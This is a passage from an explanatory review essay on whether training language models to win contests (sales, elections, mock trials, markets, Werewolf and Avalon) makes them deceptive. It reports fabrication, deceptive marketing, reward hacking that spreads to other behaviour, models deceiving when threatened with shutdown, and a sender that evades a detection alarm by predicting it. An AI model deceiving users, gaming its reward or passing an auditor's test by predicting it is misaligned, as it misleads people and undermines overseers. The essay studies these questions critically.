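| Sales: win rate | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: win rate | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
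| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: win rate | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Of the 20 rates for trained models, 18 are higher than before training. The largest increase is in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which almost tripled with text feedback, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter, although Llama also won more often. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products slightly more often but won hardly any more customers than before.

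To identify "disinformation", the judge looked only for numbers or quantities that were missing from the source. For example, one article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model wrote that it had killed 80. This test would also flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere, and it would miss a false claim without numbers.

In sales, the judge looked for unfair or deceptive trade practices. For example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention the material. Counting populism is more doubtful, because a speech can promise to "take back" Washington without misleading anyone. El and Zou include it because they think such language oversimplifies issues, erodes trust in institutions and divides people.

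### The "6.3% increase in sales"

El and Zou write in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and the version listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same figures. The 6.3 is how far Llama's win rate rose above 50%. Every simulated shopper had to choose one of the two pitches, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would buy more.

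The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The win rate rose from 50% to 56.3%, a relative increase of 12.5%. In percentage points, the win rate rose by 6.3 and the harm by 0.3.

The two figures also come from different training runs. Llama's 6.3-point gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from text feedback, where the gain was 5.9 points. The election figures mix two models. The 4.9-point gain in votes is Llama's with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism are Qwen's with rejection fine-tuning. The mismatch doesn't always exaggerate the harm, since disinformation rose even more, by 26.2%, in the run that gained 4.9 points. Only the social media figures all come from one run.

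### How much of the increase is noise

El and Zou ran the judge three times on each set of messages and averaged the results. For Llama's sales pitches, the judge flagged 2.54% of messages both before training and after text feedback in two of the three runs. The whole 14.0% rise comes from the other run, where the rate rose from 1.76% to 2.73%.

If we treat the 1,024 test items as a random sample, Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is much too large to be due to chance. None of the other increases in the table would pass the usual significance test on its own, although a test that compared messages item by item might be more sensitive.

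In a second set of experiments, El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, such as a 27-year-old man with little education and a low income who lives in a city. The trained models still won more often, but 7 of the 20 rates of harm fell. Populism and misrepresentation rose in every comparison. El and Zou consider these results robust and the others more sensitive to the choice of audience.

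The untrained models had never received the audience's feedback, so the audience should not have affected their results. Yet Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media before training was 1.66% in one set of experiments and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Differences of one or two percentage points can evidently appear without any training, and most of the increases in the table are smaller than that. The evidence for Qwen's increase with text feedback is stronger, because its rate reached 4.79% with both audiences.

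El and Zou checked the judge on only 20 messages for each kind of harm, half of them harmful, by comparing its verdicts with people's. It caught 8 of the 10 misleading sales pitches and 6 of the 10 posts encouraging unsafe behaviour, and it cleared all 10 harmless messages in each set. But a judge that wrongly flags one harmless message in 50 would probably clear all 10 too, and its mistakes could make up most of the flags when the overall rate is about 2%. False alarms at a constant rate wouldn't by themselves create an increase, but the trained models' livelier style could create one if it set off more false alarms.

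### Whether dishonesty did the winning

The flagged messages are too rare to explain most of the models' gains, unless the judge missed a great deal of dishonesty. With text feedback, Llama's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by 0.32 percentage points. If each of those extra pitches had won every vote instead of half, they would account for only 0.16 points of the 5.9-point rise in its win rate. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts gives at most 1.6 points of a 7.5-point rise.

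El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one by the untrained Llama and one by Llama after text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to its win rate with the simulated shoppers. This is evidence that training on a simulated audience can teach a model to write pitches that people like better. But at the rate the judge found, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether people fall for misleading pitches.

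The reported p-value of 0.00016 is also too low, because it was calculated as if the 925 choices were independent, when about 19 people judged each pair. If two people's answers about the same pair had a correlation of only about 0.15, the result would no longer be statistically significant.

Companies have an obvious reason to train models on real customers' responses instead. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that Meta trained to write ads like those that had performed well. Too much training made the ads irrelevant or repetitive. This side effect differs from dishonesty, and an advertiser would notice it. OpenAI refused to let El and Zou fine-tune its model on election material but accepted their sales and social media data.

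### A prosecutor rewarded for belief

The closest follow-up found a much larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models as prosecutors in 1,121 historical trials at London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence, which makes it easier to identify inventions. Over three rounds it tries to convince a simulated juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant is guilty. Its reward is

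R = μ_3 − μ_0 + 0.1 × f

where μ_0 is the probability of guilt the juror starts with, μ_3 is the probability after the third round, and f is a score for following the required format.

With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the smallest prosecutor raised the probability of guilt by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although its instructions told it to be honest. Prosecuting the theft of a sailor's bag, it invented a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. (The records end in 1913.)

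Lying was unusually effective because the juror was told that the prosecutor might withhold evidence, but that whatever it revealed was always true. There was also no defence lawyer to object to the video. A juror who could check the evidence might have taught the prosecutor to stop inventing it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that simulated jurors may not behave as people would.

Some of the false claims may have been mistakes. When Wei and colleagues showed the models fabricated claims and asked whether they were true, the models often said yes, and they became worse at spotting the same claims as training went on. They also made more errors when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. The prosecutor's false claims still count as deception under the behavioural definition used for Cicero, because they recurred and helped it win. But the recognition errors matter for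 prevention, because a model can't follow an instruction to avoid fabrications if it can't recognise them.

Training doesn't always have this effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that 50 steps of reinforcement learning in favour of a business changed its model's rate of deception by only 2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wei and colleagues trained for twice as many steps, but the tasks also differ, so the number of steps may not explain the different results.

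### Paying for honesty during training

The obvious remedy is to include honesty in the reward. Wei and colleagues had a model check each trial for 11 misaligned tactics, including fabricating evidence, distorting it and impersonating the court. They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each tactic the prosecutor used. The penalty is heavy, since raising the stubborn juror's certainty from 10% to 100% earns only 0.9.

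After 200 steps, the penalty had reduced the number of misaligned tactics by 55–57%, or by 60–72% when the researchers first trained the prosecutors to imitate honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini. But training with the penalty increased the prosecutors' effect on the juror by only 26–49%. Without it, the effect grew by about 75% for the smallest prosecutor and more than doubled for the next size up.

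The penalty worked better against coercive tactics than against distortions such as fabrication. One reason may be that it counts each tactic only once per trial, so inventing six pieces of evidence brings the same 0.3 penalty as inventing one. Penalising each false claim might work better, and Wei and colleagues already count such claims.

Remedies that did not change the reward mostly failed. Listing forbidden tactics in the prompt, or first training the prosecutor on honest arguments, helped initially, but the effect wore off as the prosecutor learned what won. Training it to recognise fabrications made it nearly perfect at recognising them, but it still used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

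The same model imposed the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of the improvement may come from the prosecutor learning to avoid detection by that model. Wei and colleagues had human reviewers check the model's verdicts on 30 trials, and the reviewers agreed 95% of the time. Half of the models in those trials had been trained with the penalty, which makes this problem less worrying, though 30 trials is a small sample.

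### Sellers that needed no training

Competition can lead models to make false claims even when nobody has trained them to compete. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models wrote descriptions of real data-gathering tools. Their only instruction was to get their tool chosen more often. Other AI agents then picked tools from the descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew what each could do.

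Models from all five developers exaggerated, but to very different degrees. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, each description of an Amazon tool ended up with an average of 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted. The other four models each averaged 0.8 or less. Gemini's sellers also copied one another until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly chose by list order. The buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than choosing at random. Testing only one model could therefore have made competition look almost harmless or ruinous, depending on which was chosen.

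Telling sellers to be honest may not be enough. In a simulated market, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found that models competing for sales invented product features in 63–80% of listings despite an instruction to be truthful. The researchers' solution was to make lying cost sales, using only customers' complaints. After each round, a seller's reputation falls by

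P = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the share of customers who complain, τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c and λ set how severe the penalty is. With the paper's values of τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, a seller loses nothing if 5% of customers complain. If 17.5% complain, a seller with the worst reputation loses 0.1c and one with the best loses 0.46c. Trusted sellers lose more because customers in the model scrutinise them less, so each complaint probably indicates more lies.

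The penalty sharply reduced invention when the researchers also sent sellers a short note each time their score fell, suggesting that they reconsider their behaviour. In another simulated market, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that combining reputations with warranties almost eliminated deception when sellers faced higher fees or a debt crisis, but it does not make the same claim for a price war.

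Remedies based on complaints depend on people finding out that they have been misled. A customer who buys a "silicone" watch case will probably discover what it is made of, but someone who reads an invented death toll on social media may never learn that it was wrong.

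## Language models in games of hidden roles

False claims are easier to catch in Werewolf because the software running the game records each player's secret role, so researchers can check what players say against that record.

In Werewolf, most players are villagers and a few are werewolves, and only the werewolves know who is which. Each night they kill a villager, and each day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote to expel someone. The villagers win by expelling every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they are as numerous as the villagers. In Avalon, players vote on who goes on each mission, and hidden evil players try to get onto the teams and make the missions fail. In Among Us, impostors kill crewmates who are busy with tasks, and the group meets to decide whom to eject.

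Hidden-role games interest researchers because some players must hide who they are while the others try to identify them. This lets them measure both lying and lie detection in a single game. As in poker, everyone has agreed to a game that includes deception, but here players deceive one another in words.

### A public league for Werewolf and poker

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, run Game Arena, a public league in which language models play one another. It began with chess in 2025. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of Werewolf and poker, on the grounds that real decisions are rarely made with the complete information available in chess. According to Chrome Unboxed, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said the reason was that harder tests were needed. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves*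 (2026) adds that Werewolf tests communication and teamwork, which agents need when they work together.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every ranking when the new games launched in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. This Is Game SEA's *Google DeepMind Tests AI in Werewolf and Poker on Kaggle Game Arena* reports their rankings only for chess and Werewolf, where they came first and second. Google has since released newer models.

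The rules of the games decide who wins in Google's league, so the lead its own models hold there is less suspicious than it may look. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* also promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models for the final chess rankings. A high place in Werewolf is harder to interpret, because it can come from lying well, catching liars or both. Game Arena is meant to measure models, but a public ranking also gives developers a reason to improve them at whatever it measures, including lying.

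### Deception that nobody trained for

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us between copies of Meta's Llama 3.2, which had no training for the game. They divided deceptive statements into falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving out a relevant fact) and equivocation (misleading through vagueness while remaining technically true). An impostor who says "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened" is equivocating.

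Google's Gemini labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment, and could not classify the rest. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalises outright lies but not vagueness, so models mislead by being vague, which carries less risk.

A more mundane explanation is that the impostors rarely stated facts, so they had few chances to state false ones. About 98% of what they said was suggestions and instructions, such as proposing to check a room, and only 1.7% asserted a fact. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who have no secret to protect, so some of it may simply be Llama 3.2's usual style.

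Neither equivocation nor the other kinds of deception predicted who won. Impostors equivocated more in games with more ejections, which the researchers interpret as a response to suspicion. But those games usually have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 copies of gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a game in which they build up industry and armies, raid their neighbours and use up a shared natural resource. Roles are not hidden, but agents can announce whom they will attack next turn, or that they will attack nobody. The paper defines a lie precisely, as an announcement that differs from what the agent then does.

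By this test, 44% of announcements were false when the instructions didn't mention permission to lie, and 65% when they allowed lying. The researchers describe no ban on lying in the first case, so the agents weren't disobeying instructions when they lied.

Most of the lies were threats that the agent didn't carry out, or carried out against someone else. Only 0.4–2% of announcements were promises of peace that the agent broke by attacking. When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, they broke fewer promises of peace, but the overall rate of lying hardly changed.

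This definition can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan, as was also true with Cicero. For example, a neighbour may have strengthened its army since the announcement, so that attacking it is no longer worthwhile. Changed plans could account for much of the original 44%, but they are a poor explanation for the rise to 65%, since permission to lie doesn't make neighbours strengthen their armies faster.

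### Asking for the plan first

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, addressed this problem by having agents write down a private plan before announcing anything. Groups of five played ten rounds of six standard games from game theory. An agent broke a commitment if it acted differently from its announcement, and the researchers called this premeditated if its private plan had named a different action from the one it announced.

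The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In groups where every player was the same model, the rate of broken commitments ranged from 0% to 98.6%, and the game mattered as much as the model. Claude broke none of its commitments in a game where everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, but broke 61.9% in a game where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss for the group. In the conditions with the most broken commitments, more than 90% of the breaches were premeditated.

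That is much better evidence of planned deception than a mismatch between words and actions. But the models were told to give their intended action and intended announcement separately, which may have suggested to them that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect what produces the model's behaviour.

Not all broken commitments hurt someone, either. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal that the others will help pay for. The Llama agents announced that they would order expensive meals but then ordered cheap ones, breaking 98.4% of their commitments. They earned an average of 2.99 points each, compared with the 2.00 each would get if everyone ordered the expensive meal. Shi and colleagues count this as deception, but it doesn't seem to have exploited anyone.

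The models sometimes became more honest with experience, without further training. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all of its commitments in the first round, before it had seen any results, but only 6% of them in the second.

### Why winning is a weak teacher

The untrained models could deceive, but deception did not reliably help them win. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning would make openly available models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters better at such games. Their stated aim was to understand how this training changes social behaviour, and they suggest uses such as tutoring and mediation.

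The researchers began with the obvious reward, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. One player learned while the others stayed fixed, and the learner's role changed from game to game. The results were erratic across six games. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged 0.25 over the run. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version of Werewolf, it finished about where it started.

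A model rewarded only for winning has trouble learning that a correct accusation helps, because many other things also decide a game, including other players' mistakes. Suppose that accusing the right player raises the villagers' chance of winning from 40% to 50%. If we compare n games in which a villager did this with n in which they didn't, the standard error of the difference in win rates is about 0.7/√n. For a difference of 0.1 to be twice its standard error, n has to be about 200. Rewarding the model for naming the werewolf gives it the relevant information every time.

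The Assassin in Avalon supports this explanation. Even if the good side completes its missions, this evil player can still win by identifying Merlin, a good player who secretly knows which players are evil. When Zhang and colleagues trained each role separately, again rewarding only wins, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. It learned to give short, agreeable replies during the missions and save its effort for the final guess. Rewarding only wins worked well for the Assassin because the role's result depended largely on one decision.

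### Rewarding the skills separately

The researchers then rewarded models for identifying which side each player was on. In Avalon, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, rose from about 0.55 to 0.78. The starting accuracy was poor, since calling everyone good would score 0.60 in a standard five-player game, which has three good players. Three other models improved by 0.06 to 0.11.

Training seems to have taught Qwen to use evidence as it accumulated. In one run, its accuracy before training fell from 0.58 on the first mission to 0.41 on the third, even though it had more votes and results to go on. After training, its accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.80 over the same missions.

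Training a model to influence other players was harder. In One Night Werewolf, the model played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. It chose an innocent player and received a reward when the others voted against that player instead of the werewolf. The rate of votes against the chosen player rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B but only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B. It rose in all four repeated runs with Qwen2.5-7B, by 7.0% to 26.3%.

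This part of the study comes closest to training a model to deceive, since the Minion benefits when others believe something it knows is false. But Zhang and colleagues scored how players voted, not whether the Minion's statements were true, so the results don't show whether it learned to lie more or to accuse more convincingly.

The gains were more consistent when the models tried to get a proposed Avalon team approved or rejected, with all five improving by 10.6% to 21.3%. The other players voted once before reading the model's message and again afterward, which isolates the message's effect much better.

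A model that tries to influence other players can hurt its own side if it suspects the wrong person. Before any training, the researchers tried instructing models to plan how to influence other players, to write down their beliefs about hidden roles, or to do both. Without these instructions, Qwen3-4B won 21% of its Werewolf games as a villager. It won 12% when told only to plan its influence and 34% when told to do both.

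### Villagers who vote together

Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained all the players on one side together. Leaving out two penalties, for badly formatted answers and for leaking secrets, the reward was

R = λ_read × R_read + λ_inf × R_inf + λ_aux × R_aux

R_read scores guesses about hidden roles, R_inf scores whether other players vote as the model intended, and R_aux rewards useful events such as expelling a werewolf. Each λ weights its term. In nine-player Werewolf, the villagers' win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Against nine other models playing the werewolves, the trained villagers won 72% to 96% of their games.

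Villagers win by expelling werewolves, and the training rewarded expelling them. This is fairly close to rewarding the win step by step, although the researchers stress that winning was not part of the reward. The influence scores also need careful interpretation because the trained model controlled every villager. Most of the players it "influenced" were therefore copies of itself, which may simply have learned to vote together.

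The researchers also collected 178 ratings of complete games, 89 for the trained villagers and 89 for the untrained ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. With training, the average rating rose from 1.43 to 2.52 for overall play, from 1.35 to 2.25 for reading other players, from 1.54 to 2.70 for influence and coordination, and from 1.21 to 2.38 for strategic correctness. The average for playing like a human rose from 1.64 to 2.00, but this difference was not statistically significant in the matched comparison (p = 0.067). All of the trained villagers' averages were below 3, the middle of the scale.

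The preprint attributes these ratings to invited human participants, but it also refers to a "scalable evaluator" and an "evaluator model family", which suggests that a language model provided some of them. Either way, the raters read finished games and did not play against the models.

Other parts of the preprint are unfinished. The researchers describe DeepSeek's Avalon result for role guessing as a placeholder until a stable run is complete. The evidence for better role guessing doesn't depend on that run, but anyone comparing models should wait for it.

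### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from competition without training the underlying models. Two agents bid for a client's contract, and each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. After a contest, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only the bids, and an auditor, who compares the bids with the private profiles.

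The researchers define deception as strategic behaviour that intentionally misleads others to improve the chance of winning, though in practice the auditor counts false claims. By that measure, six leading models deceived in 84–94% of single-round contests before any revision, even when they had no instructions about deception. After one revision, they deceived in 90–98% of contests, and their win rates had risen from 2–10% to 20–48%.

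Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes agents towards deception, and the share of turns containing a false claim rose for all six models. But the extra lies probably don't explain most of the extra wins. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, while its false claims rose only from 3.46 to 3.92 per contest. The new instructions may have made its bids more persuasive in other ways.

Agents that the researchers steered towards honesty could win too. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest after such a revision. That isn't quite a victory for honesty, because it and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, then made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per contest, compared with about 3.7 for agents without this guidance. (Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.)

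The researchers also call deception "evolutionarily stable", which normally means that a few agents using another strategy could not do better and spread. One round of revision can't establish that, but it does show that agents can gain a lot from very little competitive experience. These agents could read the whole contest and work out why they had lost, so they had more to learn from than Zhang and colleagues' models did when they were rewarded only for winning.

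## Whether training to win is a distinct safety risk

After one round of competition, the bidding agents that Ying and colleagues studied won more contests and made slightly more false claims. The safety questions are whether training to win generally makes a system less honest, and whether any change also appears outside the contest. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | Stated purpose | What the training maximised | Tested against people? | What else the training changed |
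|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker programs | Studying decisions with hidden information | Chips | Yes, and they beat professionals | Nothing measurable, since they can only fold, call or raise |
| Cicero | Cooperating with people through conversation | Planner: game score, while staying close to human play. Language model: imitation of people | Yes, in 40 online games | Nothing outside Diplomacy, the only thing it can do |
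| Models trained to haggle | Teaching models to bargain and protect their users' limits | Mostly the model's own share of the surplus | Not in the 2026 studies | More invented market prices in one study; honesty elsewhere not measured |
| GPT-5 against business students | Measuring negotiating skill | No training for the contest | Yes; it won on price and roughly tied on a job offer | Not applicable |
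| Agents in trade | Saving buyers' time; studying markets run by agents | Mostly instructions rather than training | Pactum deals with real suppliers; the experiments matched agents with agents | Not applicable to the experiments |
| Models trained to persuade | Measuring a possible danger | Predicted change in people's attitudes | Yes, in tens of thousands of conversations | Slightly fewer accurate claims; other tasks not measured |
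| Models trained on audience approval | Finding out whether competition makes models less honest | Votes of a simulated audience | Only for sales pitches, with 38 people | More misleading messages in most comparisons, often within the noise |
| Models trained on hidden-role games | Understanding how training changes social behaviour | Wins at first, then correct guesses and influence on votes | No; raters only read finished games | Honesty not measured |

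The last column has the biggest gaps. Several teams counted false claims made during the contest, but none of them trained a language model to win and then tested how truthful it was when used as an ordinary assistant.

The safety argument combines several claims, some of which could be wrong even if others are right. Chen and colleagues argue that deception appears when a system has an incentive to deceive, the ability to do it, and circumstances that trigger it, such as weak supervision. Training to win could supply the incentive and improve the ability, but the circumstances depend on how people use the system after training.

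### When a lie earns a reward

A reward for winning encourages whatever wins. Suppose a false claim adds g to a model's reward, and a checker catches the claim with probability d and subtracts a penalty k. Training then favours the false claim when

g > d × k

With no checker, d is zero and any gain makes a false claim profitable. The trained buyer's claim in the cologne sale that it could go no higher than $30 added at most 0.15 to its reward. Under the penalty of 0.3 that Wei and colleagues used for their simulated prosecutors, a checker would have to catch such claims more than half the time to make them unprofitable. A checker could easily do this for claims about a budget the software already knows, but checking what a rival shop charges is much harder.

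Lying doesn't always help, though. Ying and colleagues compared bids written with and without explicit permission to deceive, before their agents had revised any instructions. With permission, all six models made false claims in a larger share of their turns. GPT-5's share rose from 64% to 78%, but its win rate rose only from 6% to 8%, and no model's win rate changed by more than 4 percentage points. False claims didn't make the British persuasion models more convincing either.

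A model also doesn't necessarily lie just because it is competing. In *Lying to Win* (2026), three general-purpose models played games in which deception could help them. None of them deceived when only winning or losing was at stake. When the instructions threatened the model with shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived in 27% of games and a large Qwen model in 42%, while GPT-4o still never did. The experiment varied the instructions and involved no training, so it can't show how rewarding a model for thousands of wins would affect its behaviour.

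If the reward leaves out honesty, the model's honesty comes to depend on whether lying helps it win that particular contest. Lying helped a great deal with a simulated juror who had been told that everything the prosecutor revealed was true, but it would help much less with customers who can return the product.

### How a deeper reasoner exploits a shallower one

Another concern is that a system skilled at modelling opponents could turn that skill on its users or supervisors. *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could work when one party reasons more deeply about the other.

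In the first game, a sender gets 1 unit of money each round and offers part of it to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

The simplest senders don't model the receiver. Some aim to keep a minimum amount for themselves, and others make random offers. The receiver reasons one level deeper, using the offers to work out which kind of sender it faces. It should refuse low offers from a sender with a minimum, because refusals push that sender to offer more, but accept any offer from a random sender, whose offers don't change in response to refusals.

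A more sophisticated sender can simulate this reasoning. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which makes it look random, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver accepts the lower offers because it believes refusing would be pointless.

More evidence doesn't help the receiver, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, including a long run of stingy ones. The receiver updates its beliefs correctly, but the sender it faces isn't among the possibilities it considers. Alon and colleagues argue that, in such models generally, an agent can't fully model an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does.

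### An alarm for the party that can't follow

The receiver can still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues give it an alarm that compares the sender's behaviour with what each type of sender it knows about would do. An action a passes if

|F̂(a) − F(a)| ≤ δ × F(a)

where F̂(a) is how often the sender has taken the action, F(a) is how often that type of sender should take it, and δ sets how much deviation the receiver tolerates.

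Suppose a random sender would choose equally among ten offers, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each should then make up a tenth of the total. With δ = 0.5, the receiver accepts frequencies between 5% and 15%, so over 20 rounds each offer has to appear one, two or three times. A sender who offers 0.1 eight times fails at once. The stingiest sequence that passes uses each of the five lowest offers three times and each of the five highest once. That gives the receiver an average of

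(3 × 1.5 + 1 × 4.0) / 20 = 0.425

per round, instead of the 0.1 or so that an unrestrained sender might try to get away with. A further test checks that the receiver's own earnings are close to what it should expect from that type of sender.

If the sender's behaviour fits none of the types, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and refuses every later offer. Refusing costs the receiver money too, but a sender that can simulate the receiver will foresee the refusals and has reason not to provoke them. In the simulations, the alarm and the threat together reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

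The sender still came out ahead. It knew how the alarm worked, so it varied its offers enough to stay within the limits. Once it ran out of offers it was willing to make, it deliberately set off the alarm and ended the game.

In a zero-sum game, players have nothing to cooperate on, so refusing to cooperate is no threat and Alon and colleagues use a different response. A player who detects an unfamiliar opponent switches to the strategy with the best worst-case outcome, as an equilibrium poker player does. In their example, this brought the two sides back to a tie.

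These are simulations of small mathematical agents, with no language models or people. The defence also requires repeated dealings, a good idea of what normal behaviour looks like, and something to withhold, conditions that many people don't meet. Someone who buys one bottle of cologne from a chatbot has, at best, something to withhold. False alarms are also a problem, since a receiver that reacts too readily will stop dealing with harmless senders.

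A developer supervising a model is in a much better position than the cologne customer. It can run the model thousands of times to learn what is normal, and it can refuse to release the model. But the sender's trick for staying within the limits should worry developers too, because a model that can predict an auditor's test can behave well enough to pass it. It is unknown whether training a model to haggle makes it better at this. In Hua and colleagues' study, skill at predicting the next move in a haggle correlated with good deals, but that skill may not carry over to predicting a test.

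### Bad habits that spread

The most alarming claim is that dishonesty learned in one task could spread to others. The evidence comes mainly from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in many others.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without mentioning them. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, the trained model wrote that AI should enslave humans. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after training, while weaker models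 hardly showed the effect.

These percentages come from a handful of chosen questions, so they don't measure how often misalignment occurs in ordinary use. The answers were also misaligned more often the more a question's format resembled the training examples. For a model trained to haggle, this suggests looking for problems first in other sales conversations.

In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, perhaps for a lesson on security. The team's original 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, had also reported the result for requested insecure code. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the assistant's behaviour matters as well as the behaviour itself. If they are right, training a model to bluff in Werewolf, where everybody has agreed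 to it, may be fairly harmless, while training it to secretly mislead a customer may not be.

Training on other kinds of bad examples has similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty then raised the honesty score to 75–79%, but 21–24% of its answers were still misaligned, so making the model more honest did not remove all the other effects of the training.

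It may not take many bad examples to make a model dishonest, since *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that mixing 1% of misaligned samples into ordinary training data was enough. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which answers would get worse.

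All these models learned by imitating bad examples, whereas the haggling models learned from rewards, so work on reward hacking is a closer comparison. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, as Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest seller did by slipping in terms the buyer hadn't agreed to. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose in runs where models learned to hack, but not in the others. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), which reports a larger experiment at Anthropic, found that cheating in training spread to more serious misbehaviour, although the model appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader.

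This suggests that cheating, rather than winning, is what spreads. A model that opens low and concedes slowly is doing what its developers asked, whereas one that invents product features despite an instruction to be faithful is rewarded for breaking a rule. On this reading, El and Zou's set-up is riskier than training a model to play poker, even though poker is more purely competitive.

*Shallow Beliefs* also suggests a remedy. When the training instructions presented hacking as acceptable, the models that learned to hack were about as well aligned elsewhere as those that never did. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. The models apparently needed to see the permission during training. Models taught beforehand, through invented documents, that hacking was compatible with good behaviour came to believe it, but this didn't stop misalignment from spreading to their other behaviour.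 Someone training a haggling model could likewise tell it that bluffing is an accepted part of the exercise. This might keep the dishonesty from spreading beyond the exercise, but lead to more bluffing within it.

None of this shows that training to win has the same effect. El and Zou use the term "emergent misalignment" in their subtitle, but they looked for misleading pitches from models trained to write pitches, and for false posts from models trained to write posts. They didn't test whether the training affected unrelated tasks, such as whether a model trained to sell watches gave worse medical advice.

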